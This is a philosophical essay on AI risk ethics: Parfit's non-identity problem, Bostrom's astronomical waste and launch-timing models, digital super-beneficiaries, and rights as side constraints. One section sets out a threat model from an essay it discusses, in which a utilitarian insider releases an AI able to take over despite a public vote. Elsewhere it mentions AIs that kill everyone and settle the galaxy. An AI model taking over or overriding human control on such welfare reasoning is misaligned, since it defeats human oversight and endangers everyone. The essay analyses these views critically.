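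The non-identity problem affects nearly every large decision, because even slight changes to people's lives alter when they conceive children and therefore who is born. In Parfit's example, a society chooses a policy of cheap energy that causes deadly floods and heat waves centuries later. The people who die in them would not have existed under a cleaner policy, so the choice was not worse for them. The same is presumably true of most people born long after a decision about advanced AI.

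The philosopher David Boonin accepts that acts like Clare's are not wrong. He admits that this is hard to believe, especially about a policy whose toxic waste kills tens of thousands of people five hundred years later, but he thinks the other solutions are worse. He says that giving a small sum to save a distant child's life would be better than keeping the money, but that most people don't think keeping it is wrong. Parfit replies that this example raises the question of how much people must sacrifice. If Clare could wait without sacrificing anything or harming anyone, it seems wrong for her to choose the much worse result.

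Parfit's own solution is that a person can benefit from being brought into existence, even though never existing would not have been worse for that person. On this view, Clare's act is wrong because it benefits one child much less than she could have benefited another. By the same reasoning, ending history after a thousand years would benefit people far less than humanity's survival would benefit the many who would then live.

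The case of Clare makes it hard to believe that only effects on particular people matter. It does not show that a larger population is better, because she will have one child either way. Parfit acknowledges that people may doubt this second claim. Anyone who accepts it must also avoid what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a big enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. He believed his principle helped to avoid this, but his draft lacked a conclusion when he died.

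### Why Bostrom puts safety before speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimates in *Astronomical Waste* how many potential lives are lost while humanity delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumes that it contains about 10¹³ stars, that advanced technology could draw 10⁴² computer operations per second from each one, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. On those figures, about 10³⁸ potential lives are lost with every century of delay, or 10²⁹ per second. If only biological humans count, with 10 billion living around each star, the loss is still more than 10 trillion lives per second.

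Bostrom concludes from these numbers that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their overriding aim, even though they seem to be a reason to develop technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny part of the time available, whereas extinction would lose all of it. He calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 1% of just one billion years is 10 million. His advice is less clear for those who care only about existing people, because those people could die of old age while waiting for the technology. He returned to this second case in a 2026 paper.

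The argument depends less on the exact figures than on the assumption that potential lives count. If they count as much as existing ones, then even on the biological estimate, less than a thousandth of a second of delay loses as many lives as there are people alive today. Almost any sacrifice by present people would then be worthwhile if it made a good future very slightly more likely. Since nobody can measure such small changes in probability, people could use the argument to defend nearly any project they believed in.

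Bostrom also defines an existential risk as one that could destroy "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no one to settle the galaxies, whereas AIs that killed everyone might settle them themselves. If those AIs had good lives, a total utilitarian would have to count them. Utilitarians can still favour caution, because an AI with arbitrary goals might fill the universe with suffering or with machines that feel nothing. That argument rests on a prediction about AIs and gives human survival no special value.

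### Utility monsters and digital minds

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines a utility monster, a being that always gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Utilitarianism seems to require that everyone "be sacrificed in the monster's maw". Philosophers could once dismiss the monster as a fantasy, because nobody benefits that much from anything.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that engineers could build "super-beneficiaries", beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare. A conscious program might run thousands of times faster than a brain and so have many years of experience in one calendar year. It might feel pleasures that no human can feel, or have desires that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist. It could also copy itself.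 If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much digital life as human life.

Once such beings exist, Shulman and Bostrom write, simple utilitarianism implies that humans should hand over all their resources and, if they are no longer useful, perish. Other moral views avoid this conclusion but still face some of the difficulty. If digital minds had an equal claim to a basic income, they could multiply so quickly that the payment would soon fall below what a human needs to live. In a democracy, they could also outvote everyone else.

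Their proposed compromise compares three ways to divide the world's resources:

| Humans receive | Super-beneficiaries receive | Value to a total utilitarian | Value from an ordinary human perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Far below the best | Best |
| 0% | 100% | Best | Disastrous |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% of the best | Perhaps over 90% of the best |

The last estimate rests on their expectation that digital minds will create so much wealth that 0.01% of it would far exceed everything humans have now. They recommend the compromise as a hedge against moral error and a way to respect different moral views and avoid conflict.

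Total utilitarianism alone would not recommend a compromise that reserves 0.01% of resources for humans, because on Bostrom's larger estimate that share could support 10³⁴ digital lives per century instead of a far smaller number of humans. Shulman and Bostrom see making the compromise last as the greater challenge. They suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority want to uphold it, then ask whether it is objectionable to engineer minds to consent.

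### Whether utilitarians in AI companies are dangerous

In September 2026, AI Frontiers published an essay arguing that utilitarians in AI companies endanger humanity. The forum post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* identifies the essay's author as Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. The essay considers utilitarians a greater threat than people who want AI to succeed humanity for reasons other than welfare, because utilitarians have more influence and their concern for others makes them more persuasive.

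In the essay's main scenario, the public votes to limit AIs' power and keep humans in control. A utilitarian employee thinks this will deprive future AIs of an immense amount of welfare, and releases an AI that can take over. The essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction, but warns that they might accept a risk of it for a large enough gain. It calls their influence a severe "insider threat".

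The essay is right about the logic of total utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom say outright that the simple version would let humanity perish, and Bostrom's definition of existential risk does not require humans to survive. The essay is less fair to *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* as a whole. It quotes the claim that total welfare "would be much greater" in a world of super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom present this as a consequence of common theories of welfare, and in the next paragraph they warn that maximising the welfare of either humans or digital minds could be dire for the other.

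The essay reports the compromise but says it would leave humans living "in a terrarium". But if the Virgo Supercluster has 10¹³ stars, the humans' 0.01% share would be a billion stars. The essay also predicts that utilitarians forced to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose the AIs. That may be true of some, but Shulman and Bostrom's reasons for the compromise are reasons against that choice.

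The essay's evidence about AI companies is thin. It says that a large fraction of the people developing AI lean towards utilitarianism, but cites no survey of their moral views. It mentions marriages and a shared house among people linked to Anthropic and effective altruism, but these ties show only that the people know each other, not how they would act. Critch guesses that some AI professionals would accept extinction because AI will be morally superior, and the essay counts them as evidence of utilitarian thinking. But someone could hold that view without being a utilitarian, because an AI could be morally better than people without being any happier. Karnofsky, whom the essay names, warned in a 2022 post that maximisation is perilous because it can damage important things that people have failed to notice.

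Utilitarians also traditionally answer the scenario by treating rights as useful rules. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill wrote that society should protect people's rights because doing so promotes the general good, above all by giving them security. Harsanyi, too, favoured judging rules by their consequences rather than judging each act separately. A rule that let employees override a public vote whenever they calculated that doing so was best would be terrible, since people make mistakes and tend to believe what suits them. This reply is convincing for ordinary decisions but becomes weaker as the stakes grow, because a utilitarian who thinks 10³⁸ lives per century are at stake may decide that breaking the rule is justified. It also protects people only as long as protecting them is useful, which is one reason others base rights on the separateness of persons.

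Mill's other ideas give humans less protection than they might seem to. In *On Liberty* (1859), he based his ethics on "the permanent interests of man as a progressive being". He also valued intellectual pleasures above contentment. Both ideas count against replacing humanity with machines that are happy about the number of stars. But an AI with greater intellectual and moral powers than any human might have a stronger claim by Mill's standard than by Bentham's.

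The best utilitarian reply is probably an appeal to moral uncertainty. A person who thinks total utilitarianism is likely but not certain to be true has a reason to avoid irreversible acts that most other moral views condemn, most clearly human extinction. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that some ways of handling uncertainty let the theory that assigns the largest values to outcomes dominate, even if it is unlikely to be true. They find it more plausible to set some resources aside for existing humans.

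AI Frontiers recommends replacing impartiality with "Eigenism", which weights each person's concern for others by how closely connected they are. This would favour humans over distant AIs but, as Shulman and Bostrom observe about principles of this kind, it may not favour human strangers over AIs that people work with every day. The essay also proposes that the government block utilitarians' influence. An employee might still release a dangerous AI for money, out of loyalty to a foreign state or by accident, so a company needs safeguards that work whatever its staff believe about ethics.

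## The case for speed from the interests of people now alive

If humanity takes an extra decade to develop superintelligence safely, future people lose very little, but many people alive today will die during that decade. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) analyzes what would be best for existing people and often finds that they should want superintelligence soon. He adopts the person-affecting view for the sake of the analysis and leaves the impersonal view for another occasion. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that the world is a simulation.

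Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease, a comparison he prefers to Russian roulette, which some critics have used. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease soon will. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that shared human goals could cure diseases and reverse ageing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

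### How much risk a longer life could justify

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If the launch fails, he assumes that everyone dies immediately.

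If x is the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The threshold is much lower if superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing turns out to be hard to reverse. Life expectancy after a successful launch is then 60 years, and the risk has to be below 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, this threshold rises to 66.7% and the earlier one to 98.6%.

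These thresholds apply only to a choice between launching now and never launching. Someone facing a 90% risk would do far better to wait if researchers could soon reduce it to 10%.

### How long to wait for a safer launch

Bostrom therefore adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay in years is:

delay = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk today and r is the rate at which it falls. The annual chance of dying is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

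Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it by about 2 percentage points. But in the model 2.5% of people die during that year, and 80% of them would have survived the launch and gone on to a very long life, so about 2% of people miss that life because of the wait. The two effects nearly cancel, and the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, a year's wait lowers it by about 5 points and only 1.25% of people miss a very long life, so a longer delay is worthwhile.

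| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best only when the risk is high and falls at a moderate or slow rate. If it falls very quickly, people don't need to wait long, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting achieves little.

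However, the model overstates how many people would die during a delay. It converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. In a population of about 8.2 billion, that would mean more than 200 million deaths a year. The real number is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or 0.76% of the population, because many people are young and will die decades from now. With the real death rate, rising gradually as today's population ages, the best delay in the 20% example is about ten years instead of eight months. The 97% threshold doesn't change, since it depends only on average life expectancy. But Bostrom also uses the 2.5% rate in his later models, so the launch dates he derives from them are probably too early as well.

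### Discounting and the value of extra years

So far, a year of life nine centuries from now has counted as much as next year, but Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18 undiscounted years, and one of 1,400 years is worth about 33. This lowers the threshold for launching now instead of never from 97% to about 44%, and even immortality would raise it only to 45%. The 97% figure therefore depends on people caring about their distant future as much as their near future.

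He then supposes that life after the launch is twice as good, which makes haste more attractive again. Finally, he allows for extra years to be worth less and less to someone who already has many. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them on the spot. The table adds these assumptions one at a time:

| Risk now and its yearly fall | Basic model | With 3% discounting | And life twice as good | And extra years worth less |
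|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling by 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
| 50%, falling by 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 50%, falling by 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80%, falling by 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

Bostrom says that none of this overturns his basic result. That is fair when the risk falls by 10% a year or more, but when the risk is 50% and falls slowly, the best choice varies between launching now and waiting 29 years.

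He also makes only a mild allowance for the diminishing value of extra years, using a curvature of 0.26, where 0 would mean that every extra year is worth the same. Someone with that curvature would turn down the coin toss but would still accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years. The number comes from health economics research that was presumably about ordinary lifespans, and nobody has good evidence about how people would value years past age 800.

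### Moving fast, then pausing before deployment

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once developers can build superintelligence, followed by diminishing returns. Until then, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research.

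In one scenario, the capability is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. The risk then falls at 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% from then on. The best pause after reaching the capability is about nine months if the risk today is 20%, 16 months if it is 50%, and just over two years if it is 80%. The 16-month figure recurs throughout his results because the fast progress ends at that point.

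If people can also choose how quickly to reach the capability, rushing is often best in the model. In the same scenario with a 20% risk, the best plan is to skip the five years and then pause for 16 months. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". By the schedule above, launch under this plan carries a risk of about 10.5%, compared with 9.4% for the slower plan, but comes four and a half years sooner.

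This result depends on a schedule that Bostrom made up as an illustration. It also assumes that researchers who reach the finished system in a hurry will learn as much from it as researchers who had five more years to prepare, and that somebody can stop at the right moment. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using up its lead on extra precautions, but he estimates that the leader is only a few months ahead. A 16-month pause would therefore require its competitors to pause too.

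He also models safety tests and finds that launching early after good results and late after bad ones is better than fixing a date in advance. The tests in his model are weak, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. Real tests would help only if the people in charge were willing to act on a bad result.

People now alive would also lose less by waiting if medicine reduced death rates without superintelligence. Bostrom says that effective treatments for ageing could justify delays of decades. A commenter on the forum version of the paper objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such treatments are, even though he models safety research in great detail. Bostrom replied that better longevity medicine would be a good way to buy time, but that progress has been slow so far.

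He stresses that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody controls the date of superintelligence, and a badly designed pause could push development into military programmes or less cautious countries, or turn into a permanent ban. A pause could also come too early and make people less willing to pause again when it mattered.

### Who gains from haste and who from delay

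The best date to launch advanced AI differs from person to person. People who are old or sick may not live to see a late launch, and people who are poor or miserable have less to lose if an early one fails. Young people with comfortable lives have more reason to wait. By Bostrom's formula, if the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, someone with 10 years left should want an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about four years.

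Bostrom concludes that prioritarians should generally favour an earlier launch than people who weigh everyone's interests equally. People in poor countries have less time to wait on average because their life expectancy is so much lower, even though their populations are younger. An early launch helps them only if the new medicine reaches them.

Prioritarians also have to decide how age affects how well off someone is. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose. If people are better off the longer they have already lived, the 10-year-old has the stronger claim. Bostrom finds this implausible and thinks it makes more sense to compare whole lifespans, which gives the two equal claims. In rich countries, the people with the shortest expected lifespans are those now around 80, since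 younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress. Giving priority to people around 80 again favours faster AI development.

This reasoning ranks people by how they would fare without superintelligence. But if the launch killed everyone, children would have had the shortest lives. A prioritarian who cares about how people actually end up must give that possibility great weight, which is a reason for delay that Bostrom does not discuss.

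The "full cup" view, as Bostrom calls it, also favours delay. On this view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer than that adds little. The old would then gain less from a successful launch, while the young could lose decades that matter a great deal. Bostrom suspects the view is appealing mainly because old age now involves illness, loneliness and the deaths of friends, which superintelligence might largely prevent. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or more, over two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

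The study is good evidence that life after 70 is worth a lot to the people living it. But someone can accept this and still think the first 70 years matter more than any later 70, and that nobody should risk a child's first 70 years to give an adult several hundred more.

Bostrom also worries that the people with the power to launch may usually be neither very old nor very sick. If so, each group of decision-makers could have its own reasons to wait, and they might postpone the launch indefinitely.

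### Why wealth justifies less risk than longer life

In *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) studies a similar choice in which the main benefit of AI is economic growth. As Bostrom summarises the model, a utilitarian planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more.

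For example, suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year it runs. The planner can switch it off permanently at any time, which ends both the growth and the risk. Suppose also that a year of life at today's standard of living is worth six times what a person consumes in a year. The planner should keep the AI running as long as the benefit of another year's growth is greater than 1% of everything people stand to lose.

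| Curvature | Value of each doubling of consumption | Best running time | Final consumption | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same as the last | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | Half of the last | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| 3 | A quarter of the last | 2.4 years | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

With a curvature of 2, unlimited wealth would raise the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7, so people who are fairly comfortable have little reason to risk their lives for more. Two planners who agree about the growth and the danger but assume different curvatures can therefore accept total risks as different as 33% and 4.4%.

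Jones also finds that the planner should tolerate far more risk if AI reduces mortality. Extra money may quickly lose value as people get richer, but a longer life gives them more years to enjoy what they have. This is why Bostrom's thresholds are so high, and they would fall sharply if extra years lost value just as quickly.

Neither planner in the example can spend money on making AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include growth without AI and safety progress during a pause. He later found an error in the code for his results on pausing, and correcting it made pausing the better choice in some cases where it had not been before. The slides for Jones's talk *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025) list a follow-up paper on how much to spend on reducing the existential risk from AI.

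### What living people want besides longer lives

In the forum discussion, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected to Bostrom's calculation, pointing out that ordinary people want more than good years for themselves. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand.

Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He had already argued that concern for family roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake and the young may want haste for their grandparents' sake. He suggested that AI could make the world easier to understand. He said the wish that the world not end belonged in the separate analysis of existential risk that he had set aside.

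The last answer is the weakest. If living people want humanity to continue, the end of humanity frustrates a desire they actually have, so a person-affecting view can count it. Unlike concern for grandchildren, this desire has no obvious counterpart on the other side.

Another commenter calculated that if the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date for a purely selfish person is eight months away, with an expected 1,120 or so more years of life. Someone willing to give up a tenth of those years for future generations would wait 11 years and still expect about 1,008. By then the risk would be about 6%, down from 19% at the earlier date. In Bostrom's model, almost a quarter of the people now alive would die during those 11 years, though at real death rates less than a tenth would.

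It is not clear how much people would sacrifice. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) predicts that average people, if asked, would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000, but he cites no survey. On the other side, a commenter cited research by Schubert and colleagues, who found that people do not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the most straightforward way. But people can find extinction terrible without finding it uniquely bad, and many might refuse to risk it for a longer life.

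### People who are not yet born

The surgery analogy leaves out future generations. When a patient dies in a failed operation, their children live on and can have children of their own, but if superintelligence kills everyone, there are no later generations. Bostrom excludes this loss by assumption, although he argued in *Astronomical Waste* that preventing it should be a utilitarian's overriding concern.

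One of Bostrom's critics in the discussion called indifference to future people "deeply sociopathic" and said that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on tiny chances of immortality. The second charge is too strong, because Bostrom's simplest model requires at least a 3% chance of success for a promised life of 1,400 years, and no medieval alchemist had that. But the required chance shrinks as the promised life gets longer. For a life of a million years it would be 0.004%, unless people discount the future or value extra years less.

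Bostrom replied that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. They spend far more on the present population than on storing nuclear waste or preventing climate change, and they leave later generations with large debts. The critic agreed that people care less about future generations but said they still care. The critic argued that if everyone became infertile but lived happily until death, practically any politician would call it a catastrophe.

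The critic seems right about this. Bostrom's evidence shows that most people would reject the view that future people count equally, but not that they would accept a view on which the end of humanity is no loss beyond the deaths of those now alive. Bostrom told commenters that, all things considered, he doesn't hold the person-affecting view. He thinks it may deserve some votes in a "moral parliament", in which different moral theories share control over a decision.

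### A certain death for most people

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of the population that dies at launch. A commenter pointed out that, under his simplest test, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The average is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than the 40 years people would have left on average without the launch.

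Most people would think this monstrous. The commenter argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think a 97% chance that everyone dies is worse, because the 3% who survived the killing could rebuild. If the killing is unacceptable, the gamble seems unacceptable too.

Bostrom answered that he did not mean his simplest model to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, although the paper's table of these thresholds is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". He said that the model shows only that life expectancy rises, and that it leaves out how the gains and losses are distributed. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the results are the same. A lottery also gives everyone the same chance beforehand but leaves some people dead and others with enormously long lives, and people who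 care about equality may object to that.

The distinction between killing and allowing people to die does more to defend a government that declines to ban AI than a company that launches one, because the company would be doing something it knew might kill everyone. The appeal to equality also has a problem, because a failed gamble produces equality only by killing the 3% as well. Parfit raised the same difficulty for people who value equality for its own sake.

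The commenter's example shows that average life expectancy can't be the only test of a launch. But people regularly accept small risks of death for benefits to themselves, as when they drive to work, so the example doesn't show that every risk is wrong. The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. Another commenter pointed out that a badly controlled AI, or one that served a few powerful people, might force others into lives worse than death, which would lower the tolerable risk.

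### Whether the paper amounts to advice

Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". He expects readers to treat the paper as an argument for speed, while Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially when the other half of the analysis may come too late. He also criticises Bostrom for ignoring consent, and fears that the paper will encourage Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, to move faster.

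Kulveit made a similar prediction in the forum discussion, and Bostrom conceded it was plausible. He said that he had no particular talent for staying "on message" and that trying harder would probably destroy whatever value his work had. He also said that the surgery analogy did not take the decision away from the patient. A patient can have the final say and still want someone to analyse the options, and similar analysis can help whoever decides about AI.

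That defence is reasonable for the models, whose assumptions Bostrom states clearly, but some of his prose is less careful. In the version of the paper on his website, he writes that it "becomes clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, even on highly pessimistic assumptions about the risk. The forum version has "plausible" instead of "clear".

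## Rights that a larger total cannot override

Bostrom compared building superintelligence to a risky operation. A patient can reasonably accept such an operation because the same person bears the risk and stands to benefit. But with superintelligence the risks and benefits fall on different people, and a gamble that is worthwhile for the old can deprive children of most of their lives. Many philosophers think utilitarians overlook this difference, and some conclude that people have rights that greater total welfare cannot override.

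### The separateness of persons

Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, argues that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons." He thinks the most natural route to utilitarianism starts from how individuals choose. People often accept a loss now for a larger gain later, which is rational, and it then seems reasonable for a society to balance losses to some members against gains to others. The utilitarian imagines an impartial spectator who sympathises so completely with everybody that he experiences all their desires as his own. The spectator combines these desires into one system and satisfies as much of it as he can, much as a shopper decides how to spend a budget. Rawls objects that this procedure merges many people into one.

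Rawls thinks the right principles for anything depend on what kind of thing it is. A society consists of separate people with separate aims, so he sees no reason to expect that the principles of prudence for one person are also right for a society. Utilitarians such as Mill defend people's rights as useful rules, but Rawls thinks liberty should not depend on a calculation of what is useful.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick also begins with ordinary prudence. People go to the dentist to avoid worse pain later, and he asks why some people shouldn't similarly bear a burden for the good of society. He answers that there are only individual people, and no social being that bears the burden and then enjoys the benefit. Sacrificing one person for others "uses him and benefits the others. Nothing more." The victim has only one life and gets nothing from the sacrifice that outweighs the loss.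 Nozick suspects that talk of an overall social good hides this, perhaps on purpose.

Nagel, in *The Justification of Equality*, a lecture from 1977, asks what it means to give equal weight to each person's point of view. He accepts that utilitarians treat people as equals, in roughly the way majority rule does. They combine everyone's interests into one "conglomerate viewpoint", in which other people's interests can completely outweigh yours even though yours counted in full. Defenders of rights keep the viewpoints separate and hold that a right gives each person "a limited veto over how others may treat him", however many people are on the other side. T. M. Scanlon later built a moral theory on the related idea of justifying principles to each person.

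### What the argument proves

One can reconstruct the argument that Rawls and Nozick share as follows:

1. A person can reasonably accept a loss for the sake of a larger gain, because the gain makes up for the loss to the same person.
2. When one person loses and others gain, their gain does not make up for the loss to the person who lost.
3. There is no larger being, such as society or humanity, that has both the loss and the gain.
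4. So the reason that justifies trade-offs within one life does not justify trade-offs between lives.
5. So trade-offs between lives need a different justification.

The argument hardly needs the premise that there is no larger being. That premise may be the easiest to doubt, since some philosophers take seriously the idea that a group has welfare of its own. But even if humanity did have its own welfare, a person who died for humanity's sake would receive none of it.

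The conclusion leaves open whether a different justification exists. Nozick thinks it doesn't, and writes that "there is no justified sacrifice of some of us for others." His claim requires a further premise, that nobody may impose a loss on a person without compensating them or getting their consent. This premise is hard to accept as a general rule. Suppose an ambulance crew can reach either five injured people at one address or one at another. The crew goes to the five, and the sixth person dies without compensation. Most people think the crew chose correctly, although the philosopher John Taurek denied that the numbers should decide such cases.

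Temkin (2009) suggests that the separateness of persons has led some people to confuse compensation with moral balancing. When five people's claims conflict with a sixth person's, the five claims may outweigh the sixth even though the sixth person receives no compensation. An essay in *Reading Nozick* (1981) similarly replies that people can weigh gains against losses without believing in "the silly idea of a social entity". They need only believe that it is worse for ten people to suffer a harm than for one.

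Nagel also considers Rawls's argument inconclusive. Even if comparing society to one person is a bad reason for adding up welfare, there may be good ones. He thinks the idea that more good is better than less is appealing enough that critics must offer a better alternative. Rawls's objection partly applies to Harsanyi's theorem, which does not merge people's desires but does apply a theory of individual rational choice to society as a whole.

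Separateness does not determine a political programme either. Rawls would tax the rich to help the worst off, but Nozick thinks it violates people's rights to force them to contribute to others' welfare. *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory* traces their disagreement to different views about what is morally important in being a person. If someone loses a job to AI, Rawls's principles could entitle them to a share of the gains, while Nozick's might protect only what they already own.

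### The utilitarian reply

Utilitarians answer that they already recognise separate persons, because they count each one's welfare. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, quote the philosopher R. M. Hare's view that "to have equal concern for all people is to seek equally their good". The people who would benefit from a sacrifice are separate individuals too, and each of them has only one life. Chappell and Meissner say that a person can't reasonably demand a veto over every policy that makes them worse off. Anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need seems to accept this.

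A deeper worry involves a character called Connie, who has two poison victims in front of her and enough antidote for one. Total welfare will be the same whichever she saves, so she feels indifferent, as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Something is clearly wrong with Connie. In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell tries to explain what it is by defending a "token-pluralistic" utilitarianism, which treats each person's welfare as a distinct good instead of a contribution to a single pool. On this view, Connie should feel torn, and she should regret the death of the person she doesn't save even if she chose well.

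This is a good answer to the charge that utilitarians must see people as interchangeable containers of happiness, but it does not change what they would do. In the example of a million people, a utilitarian who grieves for the 1,000 losers will still introduce the technology that leaves each of them 500 units worse off. Defenders of rights think the separateness of persons requires more than regret, because it limits what anyone may do to the 1,000.

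### Side constraints

Nozick calls such a limit a side constraint. It restricts what a person may do, even when breaking it would produce more good. He contrasts it with a "utilitarianism of rights", whose goal is to minimize violations of rights.

Suppose a mob is killing people and burning houses in revenge for a crime, and an official could calm it by punishing someone he knows is innocent. If his goal is to minimise rights violations, he should do it, because one unjust punishment is better than many murders. If rights are side constraints on his actions, he must not do it, even though the mob will then violate more people's rights than he would have.

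A race between AI companies could raise the same problem. Suppose that releasing one company's system would ruin the health of 1,000 people but stop a careless rival from releasing one that would ruin the health of 10,000. If the company wants to minimise rights violations, it has a strong reason to release its system, but if it accepts side constraints, it has to find another way to stop its rival.

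It can seem irrational to care deeply about a right but refuse to prevent as many violations of it as possible. Nozick replies with a comparison to tools. Suppose someone borrows a tool on the condition that they not use it in a certain way unless the gain is large enough. It is still a tool, because the borrower may use it that way whenever the gain is large enough. Likewise, people whose rights give way whenever the benefits are large enough are still partly resources for others.

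Nagel adds that a right not to be murdered, even to prevent several other murders, protects a person more strongly than a rule that only counts murder as a great evil. He admits that this doesn't explain much, because someone in the path of the mob might happily trade the stronger right for a lower chance of being murdered. Nagel thinks a full explanation must involve the relation between the person who acts and the victim, which he says philosophers understand poorly.

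Rights of this kind also support the distinction between killing people and letting them die, which Bostrom used in answering his critics. For Nagel, a right not to be killed requires others not to kill you, but does not require them to do whatever is necessary to keep you alive. A company that declines to build superintelligence therefore does not violate this right, even if people die of diseases that the technology might have cured. A government ban is a harder case, because it would also prevent sick people from paying someone willing to develop a cure.

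### Catastrophes and thresholds

Nozick leaves open whether side constraints are absolute. In a footnote, he raises the possibility of breaking them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror" and says he hopes largely to avoid the question. Rawls is more definite that outcomes matter, writing that any ethical theory that ignored consequences "would simply be irrational, crazy".

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, explains how philosophers have tried to adapt deontology to cases where obeying a duty would lead to catastrophe. Deontology is the family of moral theories in which duties do not depend mainly on how good the consequences are. Strict versions imply that it is wrong to kill one innocent person even to save a million, which most people find very hard to believe. Moderate versions give harms much more weight than benefits, but not infinitely more. Threshold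 versions keep the prohibition unless the consequences of obeying it would be bad enough, in which case the right act depends on the consequences.

Giving extra weight to harms protects people less than it seems to. In the example of a million people, if each unit of harm counts double, the technology fails because the weighted harms come to 1,000,000 and the gains to 999,000. But if each winner's gain rises from 1 unit to 1.01, it passes again. Even if each unit of harm counted a thousand times, the technology would still pass with large enough gains or enough winners.

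Nagel describes the threshold as a level of harm that breaking the right would prevent. On this view, small benefits to healthy people would not add up to a reason for ruining anybody's health. Bostrom's 10³⁸ potential lives per century would not count towards the threshold either, if people who never exist are not harmed. Human extinction would count, because it would kill the more than eight billion people alive today. A company that sincerely believed only its AI could prevent extinction might therefore claim permission to violate almost any right.

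Defenders of thresholds can require strong evidence that the catastrophe is near and that nothing else will stop it. This would exclude most such claims, especially if someone other than the company judged the evidence.

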